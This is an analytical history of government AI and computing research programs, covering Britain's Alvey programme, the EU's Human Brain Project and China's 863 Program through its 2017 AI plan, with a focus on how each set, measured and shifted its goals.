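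In January 1982 a group of academics, civil servants and industrialists met at Abingdon for four days and drafted a proposal for a five-year, £250 million program. It would have "a single focus, Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems", a British name for artificial intelligence, and work on chips and software would support that focus.

John Alvey's committee, which first met that April, made AI one of the programme's four areas. The others were software engineering, very large scale integration (putting huge numbers of components on one chip) and the "man-machine interface", which covered speech, images, displays and ease of use. The committee raised the total to £352 million but cut AI research to £26 million, about 7 percent. Chip makers were well represented on the committee, and its only academic joined after the first meeting.

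Because these changes came before approval, the baseline is the committee's report of September 1982, together with the government's statement of 28 April 1983.

### The original aims

| Aim | Original wording | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | The committee called its plan "essential to improve our competitive position in world IT markets". The government wanted products, processes and services that could be "sold in the market in competition with the rest of the world". | No figure or date |
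| Collaboration | The government's "key feature" was "collaboration between companies, Government Research Establishments, and academic institutions". | None stated, but easy to check project by project |
| Technology | The committee wanted to "promote research in all aspects of IKBS", meaning AI, and to work on "the quantification of software quality and productivity". | Mostly none |

In the statement recorded by Hansard, the government called marketable technology the "central purpose" and treated collaboration as the way to get it. Ministers argued that no company could do the work alone and that industry's involvement would ensure that the results were "fully exploited here in Britain".

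These two aims conflicted. The committee observed that collaboration "becomes easier the further it is from the product to be sold", because rivals will share early research more readily than product designs. It therefore proposed what people called "pre-competitive" research. But the further a project is from a product, the longer it takes to find out whether it has helped anyone sell something. The committee never defined "pre-competitive", and a prominent scientist told Keliher that "nobody knew what the hell they meant" by it.

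John Alvey had wanted to start from the market. He recalled arguing for this for about an hour at the first meeting before he "gave up and agreed that we should talk enabling technologies". Ostler (1990) quotes this recollection in *The Alvey Programme*, a review of a book about the program by its director, Brian Oakley, and the journalist Kenneth Owen.

One official called the Alvey committee's report "slightly amateurish" because it did not state the objectives and benefits clearly enough, and Keliher found no cost-benefit analysis in it. Alvey apparently passed the Treasury's "Red Jelly Test" for such proposals. Treasury officials replaced the name of the technology with "red jelly", and if the argument read just as well, they concluded that the department had not made a case for that technology in particular.

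A committee member defended the loose wording, saying that technology moved too fast for fixed plans. He said the Japanese had put 50 percent more transistors on a chip while ministers were considering the report. That is a good reason to avoid detailed technical targets, but a target for exports or market share would not have gone out of date in a few months.

When Keliher asked people what the program was for, some said cheaper research and others said a viable British industry, a secure supply of chips or a response to Japan and America. He thought the vagueness of its aims had protected the program, because critics could not point to a target it had missed.

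### Who paid and who chose

The Abingdon group wanted the government to pay the full cost of long-range research. Alvey's committee asked it to pay 90 percent of the cost of industrial projects whose results companies would have to share widely, and 50 percent for the rest. Treasury officials thought that getting the overall figure down to 60 percent would be a good result. According to one of them, the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said "fifty or nothing", and the figure was set at 50 percent.

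The government required companies to pay half the cost of their research because, ministers told Parliament, a company paying only a tenth might do research for its own sake. This was a sensible worry for a program about competitiveness, since a firm that spends its own money has more reason to choose work it can sell. But Keliher argues that the rule also weakened the directorate, the small government office that ran the program, because it could not easily direct companies that were paying so much. The rule also discouraged small firms, which the government had said would particularly benefit from the results.

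Thatcher also wanted a tiny directorate. A senior civil servant told Keliher that Oakley persuaded three government bodies to supply about thirty people between them, and that "the Prime Minister was not to be told". Officials also enlarged the steering committee, which she had wanted to keep to three or four members, without drawing ministers' attention to the change. More staff were probably necessary to manage £200 million of public money, but the secrecy about the budget is harder to defend. One of Keliher's sources said that the division of money among the research areas "was never allowed to be published and therefore fought over". Even the steering committee had little say, and one long-serving member said that "we decided nothing".

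### Where the money went

The Alvey Directorate opened in June 1983, and one person recalled that it did not have even a paper clip. By April 1984 it had published strategies for three of the four areas and received more than 200 applications, according to Hansard (1984). Companies were eager for the money, and a civil servant admitted that early on the staff were almost accepting projects whether they were "good, bad, or indifferent". The directorate committed 90 percent of its budget within 21 months.

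Keliher compared the committee's plan with his estimates of public and private spending up to June 1987.

| Area | Committee's plan (£ million) | Estimate to June 1987 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chip design | 115 | 132 |
| Software engineering | 70 | 54 |
| Large demonstrators | 58 | 43 |
| Man-machine interface | 44 | 48 |
| Artificial intelligence | 26 | 51 |
| Communications | 19 | 5 |
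| Education | 20 | None |

These figures are approximate because Keliher had to assume that companies matched the government's money pound for pound. The official figures were not much more reliable, since within little more than a year the program's own staff gave totals for public spending on AI ranging from £32.9 million to £43.3 million. Education got nothing from Alvey, but the education ministry had a separate £100 million scheme for training in information technology.

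AI received about twice its planned share, so Alvey did not retreat from the subject as Strategic Computing had. Chips still received the most money, although officials most doubted that public money would change anything there. The Department of Industry had assessed the plan while the committee was still sitting. One of the officials involved said the big companies would probably have done the chip research anyway, with their own money or the Ministry of Defence's.

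Bill Fawcett, who first ran the chip program, said that if Alvey was paying the big electronics companies GEC and Plessey for work they would not otherwise do, then "either Alvey has got something wrong or GEC and Plessey have". His argument assumes that companies already know which research is worth doing. The case for Alvey was that some research was worthwhile for the country but too expensive or risky for any single firm. To justify a grant on that basis, the directorate had to find projects that a company would not pay for alone but would exploit if they worked.

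Many Alvey projects were probably safer than pre-competitive research. Less than three years into the program, about 40 percent of the projects in chips and software engineering reported good progress toward commercial use. Keliher took this apparent success as a sign that much of the work had never been pre-competitive, since new technology usually takes several years to reach production. For example, two projects improved POPLOG, a programming system that Systems Designers was already selling worldwide.

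### The large demonstrators

The large demonstrators came closest to testing the government's central purpose. Each was meant to combine research from several areas in a system for real users, and the directorate hoped the demonstrators would open new markets in five to seven years. Clarke, who had become Oakley's deputy, received 22 proposals and chose four, and a fifth was added later.

| Demonstrator | Leading participants and estimated cost | Purpose | Position in 1987 |
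|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits adviser | ICL, Logica and the social security ministry, £7 million | Apply the rules on welfare benefits to individual cases | Partly demonstrated in July |
| Mobile information systems | Racal, £7.5 million | Portable telephones, traffic reports and secure messages | Similar products already on sale |
| Design to Product | GEC and Lucas, £8.9 million | Use AI in automated manufacturing | Main parts not yet combined, with completion due in 1990 |
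| Speech-driven word processor | Plessey, £7.5 million | Type from dictation, with at least 20,000 words by 1989 | Plessey had stopped work |
| Networked systems | Nine British and foreign companies, £4 million from Alvey | Let computers from different makers work together | In progress at a shared laboratory in Cambridge |

The word processor was the most ambitious. Its developers had a lexicon of 5,000 words by April 1986, and one of the software packages, written at Edinburgh University, was already on the market. But Plessey stopped work in 1987 because it could not raise the money to continue. It also blamed its own weak marketing skills and the lack of a powerful enough computer. The project had used more than half its time but less than a fifth of its budget, which suggests it had been in trouble for a while.

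The benefits adviser had a clearer use. Its project leader hoped people would be able to use machines in libraries and supermarkets to find out what benefits they were entitled to. Some of the ministry's staff saw the system as a threat to their jobs.

Keliher thought that most of the demonstrators were too close to existing markets to make full use of Alvey's research. Racal's project, which was aimed at an existing market, supports this view. It was producing things people wanted, but similar products were widely available within three years of its start, so it can hardly have depended on research that would take five to seven years to produce results. Plessey's project, the other one in telecommunications and speech, had the opposite problem, because it aimed well beyond what the company could finance.

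The networking project was an odd fit for a program about British competitiveness, since its members included Digital Equipment and Hewlett-Packard from the United States and Olivetti from Italy. Including them made technical sense, because a standard for connecting different computers is of little use if only British companies adopt it. But their participation made it harder to say whose competitiveness the project was meant to improve. Ministers did not settle such questions in advance. When an MP asked in November 1985 what criteria would govern the exploitation of Alvey's results outside the European Community, the minister replied that the criterion would be "the national interest in the light of conditions prevailing at the time" (Hansard, 1985).

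### How much collaboration there was

Oakley's staff helped form consortia by telling companies which partners they lacked. They sometimes put direct competitors together, which led to long arguments over contracts. They also organized clubs and annual conferences for researchers.

Keliher's figures for the four research areas show that just over half the projects, 157 of about 306, included both companies and universities. Another 116 involved only universities, and 33 only companies. Joint projects made up a much larger share by value, because the 116 university-only projects cost less than £12 million in total. The directorate gave each university-only project an industrial "uncle", an expert who would take an interest in the work and keep it practical. Oakley later regretted not taking the uncle projects seriously enough.

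The program's electronic mail service failed. Only 600 of nearly 2,000 participants registered, and together they sent about forty messages a day. One official explanation was that participants lacked a sense of community. Keliher thought the system was too hard to use, which was embarrassing for a program that was spending £48 million on the man-machine interface. He was probably right, since the people he interviewed were enthusiastic about working together, and only three of the sixty-odd criticized collaboration.

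### Evaluating a program while it ran

Alvey's managers let outsiders study the program while it was still running. By 1987, evaluators from the Science Policy Research Unit at Sussex University and PREST, a similar group at Manchester, were studying it. One of Alvey's directors complained that the program was "over-evaluated". Guy and Georghiou (1989) called this kind of study "real-time evaluation" in *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research*, a paper for the United Nations.

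The main advantage of real-time evaluation is that evaluators can ask people what they are trying to achieve before anyone knows the results. This makes it harder for participants to claim later that they had always wanted the results they got. Ten years after the Fifth Generation project began, Shapiro had to rely on an old report of his own for such a record. Evaluators can also warn managers about problems in time to fix them. Alvey's evaluators had less room to do this than the term "real-time" suggests, because the directorate had committed nearly all its money by early 1985. After that, their findings could still change how people ran their projects but could do little to change which projects they ran.

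PREST based most of its evaluations on opinion surveys, supported by statistics. Participants can say fairly reliably whether they worked with a new partner and found it useful, but they are much less able to say whether British industry will sell more in five years' time, or whether it would have done so without the program. Such evaluations therefore tend to produce stronger evidence about collaboration than about competitiveness, even if the evaluators care equally about both.

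The full *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy, 1991) ran to more than 200 pages. Two of the program's three public funders, the Department of Trade and Industry and the research council, commissioned and paid for it. It came out three years after Alvey's scheduled end, which left time to look for commercial results but was too late to affect the government's decision about a successor.

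Parliament's auditors reported much sooner, in March 1988, three months before the program was due to end. The National Audit Office's *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988) examined the program's value for money. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee (1988), which examines government spending, issued its own report under the same title. Strategic Computing did not receive this kind of formal scrutiny.

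An audit at that date could examine how the directorate had spent and managed its money, but it was too early to judge the programme's effect on competitiveness. One of the large demonstrators still had two years to run, and few products based on early research could have reached the market. Even a later audit would have had no target to measure against, because the government had never said how much it expected competitiveness to improve.

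### The results by 1990

The evidence on whether the program met its technical aims is mixed. A group that included GEC and two universities developed a liquid crystal display that ran at a record low voltage. One of Keliher's sources in the program called its work on the design of new kinds of computer "probably the envy of the world", but admitted that British researchers were still buying American tools for building AI systems.

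Ostler was much harsher. He wrote that software engineering was no closer to methods that industry could adopt, and that the man-machine interface was still a "ragbag" of loosely related subjects. He noted that James Lighthill's critical 1972 report on AI, which had badly damaged the field's reputation in Britain, still had defenders. Keliher's sources mostly described individual projects, while Ostler described whole fields, so they could both be right. Ostler also knew the work at first hand, having been an assistant director in the government office that ran Alvey's successor.

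There is more agreement about collaboration. Ostler reported that people widely saw it as Alvey's greatest distinctive legacy, and Stansell, in *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration*, expected it to continue after the last project ended. But Ostler found no evidence that collaboration had helped industry adopt new technology faster, which was its purpose.

The program did worst on competitiveness. Ostler wrote that Britain had "less of a VLSI industry than it did at the outset", although chips had received more money than any other area. The money may still have helped, since the industry might have shrunk even more without it, but the program did not produce the result ministers had promised.

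In *Look Back in Alvey*, Oakley, who directed the program, credited it with better collaboration, a pool of skilled technologists and new techniques in industry, but conceded that it had not yet led to many commercially successful products. He argued that support for research cannot build a high-technology industry unless companies also have good conditions for investment, and he blamed years of high interest rates in Britain.

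Oakley had an obvious interest in blaming something outside his control, but Plessey's failure to raise money for its word processor is the kind of case he had in mind. His argument is also a criticism of the original promise, since ministers had assumed in 1983 that involving companies in the research would be enough to get the results exploited. If Oakley was right, Alvey could have met all its technical aims and still missed its central purpose.

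He listed collaboration as an indirect benefit, not an excuse for the missing products, and still judged the program by what it had brought to market. Other people were less careful to separate collaboration from the program's commercial goal. In November 1985, a speaker in the House of Lords still described collaboration as a means of "harnessing technical strength to industrial objectives", according to Hansard (1985). But when an MP asked in January 1988 what Alvey was for, a defense minister began by calling it a program of "pre-competitive collaborative research", as Hansard (1988) records. His answer is weak evidence of a new goal, because he was speaking about another department's program. The argument over Alvey's successor is better evidence.

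### The proposed successor

In October 1985 an MP asked what support would follow Alvey. The government replied that researchers and companies were still forming their views and that it would also have to consider European plans, according to Hansard (1985). A committee under Sir Austin Bide, the head of the drug company Glaxo, then spent most of 1986 on a proposal. Unlike Alvey's committee, it included businesses that used computers, such as Barclays Bank and the supermarket chain Sainsbury's.

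Bide's committee again made competitiveness the main goal, and extended it to the users of information technology as well as its makers. It wanted groups of suppliers and customers to build working systems together, such as electronic payment in shops and safer software for railway signals. Research would serve the needs these projects revealed. Stansell's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* reported that the committee asked for $800 million for research and $700 million for applications.

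This was a reasonable response to Alvey's main weakness, but an awkward request to make of Thatcher's government. Keliher pointed out that competing banks might use public money to develop a system together, which went well beyond sharing early research. The committee reported in November 1986, and almost a year later the directorate's staff still did not know what would happen to them.

The government eventually chose a much smaller national program and relied more on ESPRIT, the European research program. Ostler put the new national budget at less than £60 million over three years, compared with Alvey's £200 million over five. By those figures, annual spending fell by at least half, but in the same review he also wrote that the government had cut 90 percent of the money for collaboration within Britain.

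Timothy Walker, who directed Alvey's successor programme, gave what Ostler considered the best intellectual case for the change. Walker argued that if Alvey had helped to reduce the barriers to collaboration, the job was done, and if it had not, there was no point in trying again.

The argument works only if collaboration was the goal. If the goal was to sell British products, breaking down the barriers was the first step, and the government still had to ask whether companies could turn the shared research into products people would buy. Walker thus treated the means as the end, at a time when the choice of criterion affected how much money the next program would get. Ministers had never announced such a change, and they may have had other reasons to spend less, such as a general dislike of industrial subsidies.

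In April 1988 the MP Jeremy Bray told the government that relying on ESPRIT had left a "void" in support for applying new techniques (Hansard, 1988). Bide's committee had wanted to spend nearly half its budget on such support.

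## The Human Brain Project in Europe

About thirty years after it launched ESPRIT, the European Commission held a contest to choose two much more ambitious research programs. It named the winners on 28 January 2013 in a press release, *Graphene and Human Brain Project win largest research excellence award in history*, and said each would receive €1 billion over ten years. One program would develop graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The other was the Human Brain Project, directed by Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne.

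The project counts as a state AI program because the Commission funded it as information technology, through its department for communications networks and technology. In the Commission's final evaluation, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) noted that the original proposal did not mention AI by name. But in October 2010 the project had proposed brain-derived computer chips, and robots with "genuine intelligence" that might one day work as carers and butlers.

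### Markram's claims and the contract

Markram made his best-known promise at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford in July 2009, where he said that building a brain was not impossible and that "we can do it within 10 years". If it worked, he said, his team would send a hologram to speak at the conference (transcript of the documentary *In Silico*, Film Platform, 2024). *Artificial brain ’10 years away’* (Fildes, BBC) reported the promise as a plan for a detailed, functional human brain.

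At that time Markram's team had simulated one column from the cortex of a newborn rat, a cylinder of tissue with a few tens of thousands of cells. The human brain has 89 billion neurons, more than a million times as many. In 2012, while the contest was still running, Markram explained how he would scale up in Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*. Critics objected that nobody could measure the connections among the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Markram agreed and proposed to predict most of them instead. His team would measure a sample of neurons, work out the rules that determine where each type of cell occurs and how the types connect, and have a computer build a brain from those rules. If the simulated cells behaved differently from real ones, the team would correct the rules and try again. It would start with a rodent brain and use that as a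 template for the human one.

In the article, Markram was more careful about dates than he had been in Oxford. He wrote that scientists "could be" running the first human brain simulations by the end of the decade, but also that such a tool might be "a long way off". The necessary computers, a thousand times faster than those of 2012, were not expected until about 2020, and even they would not be able to simulate a human brain molecule by molecule.

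The Human Brain Project's 2010 proposal was cautious in a different way. The project's main goal was "to pave the way to simulating the complete human brain", which is more modest than simulating one. The proposal's "litmus test" was to compare the models' behavior with data from real brains. Markram's article had a harder litmus test, connecting the virtual brain to a virtual body to see whether it could learn, but neither test had a defined threshold for passing.

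The Human Brain Project's first grant paid for initial versions of six computing platforms, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. The platforms were for brain data, brain simulation, supercomputing, medical records, brain-like chips and robots controlled by simulated brains. The researchers also had to attract users and carry out pilot studies. The wider project aimed "ultimately to emulate" the brain's computational capabilities, but the summary of the grant agreement gives no date for this. An auditor could have checked whether the platforms existed, but not whether the project was on course to emulate a brain.

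Outsiders had good reason to treat simulation as the project's success criterion, though it would be unfair to hold more than a hundred partner institutions to Markram's remark about a hologram alone. Markram was the project's director, he made similar claims while the Commission was choosing a winner, and simulation was the main goal of the group's own proposal. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) called a computer simulation of the human brain the project's "central aim".

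### The budget

Horizon 2020 Projects' *Human brain and graphene win FET* reported that the Commission planned to provide half of the €1 billion and the participants the rest, beginning with €54 million for the first thirty months. Later estimates of the total rose to €1.19 billion.

By June 2018 the Human Brain Project (2018) expected about €406 million from the European Union over its ten years. The final figure was €607 million, which Pipa and colleagues describe as EU funding, but the project's brochure *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023) gives the same amount "including partner contributions". The brochure's description is more plausible, because otherwise the EU would have paid about 50% more than the project expected with five years to go. Either way, the project received well under the advertised €1 billion.

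### The open letter of 2014

In June 2014 the project's leaders submitted a plan for the next phase that removed an entire neuroscience subproject, and with it 18 laboratories. On 7 July, 154 European neuroscientists sent the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They wrote that many laboratories had refused to join at the start because the approach was too narrow, and that the new plan narrowed it further. They also criticized the project's governance and lack of openness, and doubted that the project could form the core of European brain research.

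Zach Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon and one of the signatories, complained most directly that the project's goals had changed. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*, he called it a narrow computing effort that, "contrary to how it was sold", had no realistic plan for understanding brain function.

If the Commission could not guarantee a proper review, the signatories wanted it to move the money to broader neuroscience, preferably as grants to individual researchers. Many of them could have applied for this money, so they had an interest in the outcome. But the 2010 proposal had listed at least six of them, including Edvard Moser and Michael Häusser, among the scientists interested in taking part, so not all the signatories had opposed the project from the start.

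The letter passed 700 signatures within three weeks and eventually 800. According to the science blog The NESS (2014), the project's leaders replied that they were "saddened" by a letter that "divides rather than unifies" brain research. Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014) reported that the Commission defended the project's right to set its own research scope but would look at its management.

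The signatories also pledged not to apply for "partnering projects", the research that national agencies were supposed to fund alongside the Commission's core project. These accounted for about half of the planned budget, some €50 million a year, so a boycott by leading neuroscientists could have left the Human Brain Project well short of its planned funding.

### The mediation and the new management

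That autumn the project's board of directors started a mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt of the research center in Jülich, Germany. The center was one of the project's partners, and the 27 members of his committee came from both inside and outside the project. Even so, all but two agreed with the critics "almost point by point", according to *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015), the AMICOR blog's copy of a Scientific American article.

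The committee published its 53-page report in March 2015. It told the project to choose "concrete and achievable long-term objectives" that it could reach in the time available, concentrate on fewer activities, and bring back the research on cognition. It also wanted the project to describe its mission "clearly and faithfully" to the public. Research Professional News highlighted the committee's warnings about money, which arose because EU funding was falling, the scientific goals were widening, and national agencies were reluctant to become partners.

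A separate panel reviewed the project for the Commission. Yirka (2015) wrote in *Human Brain Project review panel recommends reforms* that the panel considered several reforms necessary to keep the project on course. In a briefing to national funders that September, the Human Brain Project (2015) called the Commission's review "positive".

The board took over the powers of the three executive directors, including Markram, and voted to restore cognitive neuroscience. By 2016 the project had a new structure. A board with one representative from each member country made the final decisions, a second board led the science, and a directorate managed the work. In *The Human Brain Project*, Amunts, Ebell and colleagues (2016) described this structure as partly a response to criticism that the old one lacked checks and balances. Ebell (2016) told funders that the project had faced "existential challenges"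 in 2014 and early 2015.

Strategic Computing's managers had replaced their goals without telling Congress. By contrast, researchers outside the Human Brain Project forced its leaders to reconsider in public, and anyone could read the letter, the replies and the mediators' report. The critics could do this partly because the project needed their cooperation and they did not rely on it for their income.

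The critics got only part of what they wanted. They had asked for a broader program to understand the brain, and Mainen had complained that the project was mainly about computing. The reforms brought back cognitive neuroscience but also made computing infrastructure the official priority.

### From a simulated brain to EBRAINS

The change in the project's stated aim took several years.

| Date | Source | Aim |
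|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Markram, in the Film Platform transcript | Build a human brain within ten years |
| 2010 | Proposal by the Human Brain Project | Pave the way to simulating the complete human brain |
| 2013 | Grant agreement, in CORDIS | Build six platforms and ultimately emulate the brain's capabilities |
| 2015 | Briefing by the Human Brain Project | Build a shared infrastructure and a working simulation of the brain |
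| 2016 | Amunts and colleagues | Build a European infrastructure for brain science |

Amunts and colleagues wrote that after the first outside review the project's objectives "were adjusted" to put more emphasis on infrastructure. In the next sentence they wrote that its primary objective "has been confirmed" as building that infrastructure, which makes it sound as though the goal had been the same all along. They also warned that the core project was neither designed nor funded to deliver a large, fully operational facility by itself, and would need contributions from member countries.

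The Commission knew about the new emphasis and endorsed it. It awarded money about two years at a time, and each new grant required a favorable review, so it could have stopped paying. It also counts in the project's favor that its leaders adopted the new priority about a year before they released the six platforms in March 2016, when they could not yet know whether anyone would use them.

In its last phase, which began in 2020, the project combined the platforms into a single service called EBRAINS. Researchers can use it to find brain data, consult a three-dimensional atlas, run simulation software and access supercomputers. Science|Business' *Rethink for Human Brain Project as it enters the final phase* (2020) described this as an attempt to consolidate the project's legacy. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers 2022 and 2023, lists EBRAINS first among the project's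 objectives. The third objective, to increase the "capacity" for modeling activity in the human brain network, comes closest to Markram's promise.

Defenders of the project say infrastructure was the plan from the beginning. After it closed, the Human Brain Project quoted its 2012 goal on its home page, to "lay the technical foundation" for a new kind of computer-based brain research, and announced that it "has delivered". The early documents give this claim considerable support. The 2010 proposal described an internet portal through which scientists everywhere could use the project's data and computers, and all six promised platforms were infrastructure. Even Markram, in his 2012 article, compared the virtual brain to a telescope on which researchers would reserve time.

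The Human Brain Project narrowed its goals when it kept the infrastructure but stopped promising a simulated brain, and its defenders are wrong to treat this as no change. In Markram's comparison, the telescope was the simulated brain itself. The infrastructure was meant to make that simulation possible, as the inference machine in Japan's Fifth Generation project was meant to make possible computers people could talk to. The narrowing was sensible, since the mediators had asked for goals the project could reach.

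### The final evaluation

The project ended in September 2023, and the Commission published its evaluation a year later. The five evaluators set out to judge the project against its own specific objectives and the general aims of the flagship program. Pipa and colleagues described the specific objective as a "federated ICT infrastructure", meaning linked computing services, that would help researchers collect, share and model data about the brain. The project had clearly succeeded by that standard, because it had built EBRAINS.

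The panel discussed the 2013 proposal only as history. It quoted the original aim of emulating the brain's computational capabilities but did not say whether the project had achieved it. It also recalled that the simulation platform was meant to progress from the mouse brain to the human brain, then praised what the researchers had done instead. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* reported more bluntly that the project did not build an entire human brain on a computer.

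Pipa and colleagues reported enough to show that the goal was still far off. Models that link microscopic detail to behavior were at an early stage, and simulating large models cell by cell took more computing power than most researchers could get. Many of the project's whole-brain models therefore represent the average activity of large groups of neurons, which takes much less computing power.

One such model led to the project's most promising medical result. Researchers adapt it to the brain scans of a patient with epilepsy, simulate the patient's seizures and estimate where they start, which helps surgeons decide where to operate. A French trial in 13 hospitals, expected to include 356 patients, had not reported results when the panel wrote. The panel called this kind of personalized modeling "unforeseen", so the result is a good reason to value the research but provides little evidence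 about whether the original plan was sound.

The brain-inspired chips came closer to their original goal. The project turned two experimental machines, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, into services that outside researchers could use, and a company in Dresden is selling a successor to SpiNNaker. The medical platform did worse. Privacy law made it hard for hospitals to share patient data across borders, and the panel admitted that use of the platform "has remained limited".

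The project had also set itself 15 performance indicators, and the panel reported that it exceeded its targets on nine. The panel's summary gives no results for the other six. One of the nine was the number of institutions using EBRAINS, which cannot have been an indicator in 2013 because EBRAINS did not exist then.

The evaluators were less detached than the Commission's description of them as "external and independent" suggests. All five had reviewed the project before, so they knew it well but were partly assessing a direction that reviewers like them had approved. The three interviewees they named as examples were all leading members of the project. They also made at least one careless mistake, dating the mediation report to March 2014, four months before the letter that led to it.

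They also had trouble describing the change of goals. In their conclusions they praised the project because it "rapidly redefined its objectives", but earlier they had written that better communication brought public perception back into line with the project's "original transformative goals", as if the public had misunderstood a plan that never changed.

In January 2024 the Commission granted EBRAINS another €38 million to develop its services until 2026. The best test of a shared infrastructure is how many people outside the project choose to use it. The panel reported 8,475 returning users but conceded that the project's figures might be biased, because they did not separate out people who had logged in only once. It also conceded that nobody had an exact count of outside users. The panel added that even a lower number would be high for such a new platform, but it did not say what number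 would have been too low.

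## China's targets, from intelligent computers in 1986 to adoption rates in 2025

In March 1986, China's government began planning its own program to catch up in advanced technology, called the 863 Program after that date. According to Xinmin Weekly (2019), the physicist Wang Ganchang suggested a budget of 200 million yuan a year when asked how much it would need. The country's leaders approved 10 billion yuan. The program covered 15 themes in seven fields, and the leaders thought it could finish in about 15 years. Its general aim was to follow the world's most advanced work in those fields and narrow the gap with developed countries.

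Theme 306 was intelligent computers. Kahaner visited in June 1991 and summarized the theme's official aims in *Computing and related S&T activities in China (PRC)* (1991). Researchers would track foreign work on AI and advanced computing, study the theory and key technology of intelligent computers, and spread the use of AI to create an industry that made such machines. His summary includes no speeds or dates that could be used to test whether the theme had succeeded.

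Kahaner also reproduced the government's tally of the theme's results up to September 1990. The government counted 47 results, rating 12 as world level and the other 35 as leading within China. The tally had no lower rating, even though 21 of the results were only intermediate and just five had reached practical use.

### The turn to parallel machines

In March 1990 the experts in charge of the theme set up a National Research Center for Intelligent Computing Systems in Beijing, with the computer scientist Li Guojie as director. The fullest account of what happened next, Fu Xianghe's *The Dawning High-performance Computer* (2009), draws partly on an interview with Li. It describes a heated debate over whether the center should build an intelligent machine, as the program had planned, or a general-purpose parallel computer.

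The first option suited Li's own research on intelligent search, a subject close to the Fifth Generation project. But the expert group concluded that the computer industry had matured around international standards, and that a special machine for running Prolog had little future outside those standards. The center therefore adopted a new formula, a general-purpose machine "plus intelligent applications". The center would use commercial microprocessors, and its first product would be a computer in which several processors shared one memory.

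Fu lists four reasons for this choice. Such machines gave more performance for the money than traditional minicomputers and mainframes. Parallel computing was still immature abroad and no company had a monopoly, so China might catch up. The hardest part was software, which suited the Chinese team better than hardware. Once the team had mastered the technique, it could easily develop a series of machines.

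Fu does not give an exact date for the decision. The 863 Program gave the center 2 million yuan for its first machine in 1992, and five engineers went to Silicon Valley to develop the machine because parts and tools were hard to get in China. They returned in February 1993 after eleven months, so the center must have chosen its design by about March 1992. Li (2022) recalls that during his trip to the United States in 1991, a well-known Chinese-American scientist attacked the 863 Program and told him China should make keyboards, mice and displays and forget about high-performance computers. If Li remembers this correctly after three decades, high-performance computing was already an aim of the program in 1991.

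The Chinese experts thus gave up the special inference machine before the Tokyo workshop of June 1992, where foreign reviewers questioned Japan's investment in such hardware, but they kept the old name. Kahaner still described the theme as intelligent computing in August 1991, while the National Research Center for Intelligent Computing Systems, on an undated page, describes its main area as "parallel and distributed computers".

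The center completed the first machine, Dawning 1, in 1993. Dawning 1000 followed in 1995 and could perform more than a billion arithmetic operations a second. A company formed that year to sell the computers, and by 2009 it had more than 70 percent of the market for Chinese-made high-performance machines.

### Whether the change saved the program

The center replaced one goal with another, but the change is fairly easy to defend. The experts made it early, before they had spent much on hardware. Parallel computing was still unproven, so they could not know that the new machine would succeed, and Li was giving up the approach closest to his own research. The funder knew about the change because Ji Fusheng, chief engineer of the high-technology department at the State Science and Technology Commission, took part in the deliberations.

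The change also fitted the purpose of the wider 863 program. Jiang Xinsong, who led its automation field, called the program a "high-technology tracking plan" in an article translated in JPRS's *Science & Technology China* (1990). A program meant to keep up with the world's frontier has good reason to change direction when the frontier moves, and this change probably kept the theme's researchers from building a Chinese version of a machine that ordinary microprocessors were about to overtake.

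But the decision did not produce intelligent computers. Nearly all the achievements Fu lists belong to the first half of the 1990 or 1991 formula. Dawning machines helped to find oil, sequence genes, design ships and calculate the orbits of crewed spacecraft. These were valuable uses for a fast computer, but they do not show what became of the second half, the "intelligent applications". *Man-Computer Cooperative Intelligent Science and Intelligent Technology* (2004), a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, covers the AI side more directly. It groups theme 306 with the Fifth Generation project and says that after both, researchers changed their aim of "intelligent automation".

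Later accounts mostly leave out the original goal. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Dawning 1* (2024) goes straight from the founding of the intelligent computing center to its work on high-performance computers. Lin Mengxue's *863计划40年* ("Forty Years of the 863 Program"), an anniversary article from April 2026, traces the program's computing work from Dawning 1 to Chinese supercomputers among the best in the world.

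The center's measure of success changed again after 1995. Both early machines had found too few users. One reason was that the engineers had modified the operating system, so software bought abroad would no longer run on Dawning 1000. The center decided to build servers for a wide range of customers and stop trying to match the world's best on any single measure, such as speed. Fu still lists among Dawning's main achievements that two later models reached tenth place in the world ranking of supercomputers by speed.

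Some of the evidence for Dawning's wider importance is also weak. Ji, who had helped choose the new direction, later said that foreign companies had cut their prices to compete with Dawning, and that this saved Chinese customers far more than the state had spent on it. Fu quotes him but gives no figures. Fu also writes that the United States lifted its ban on selling China computers capable of a billion operations a second three days after Dawning 1000 was completed in 1995. Science and Technology Daily (2014) tells the same story about Dawning 1 in 1993, and credits the decision to the Western committee that controlled such exports. The two accounts disagree about when the ban was lifted and by whom, so at least one is probably wrong.

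### The plan of 2017

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’ (2017)* (2017), an English translation, calls it a "seminal document". The plan was much more specific about dates and money than theme 306 was. The table combines the scientific goals summarized in China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) with the industry targets in Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017).

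| Year | Science and technology | Core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the world's advanced level | More than 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory | More than 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | Generally lead the world in theory, technology and applications | 1 trillion yuan |

By 2030 the plan also expected AI to bring related industries to 10 trillion yuan.

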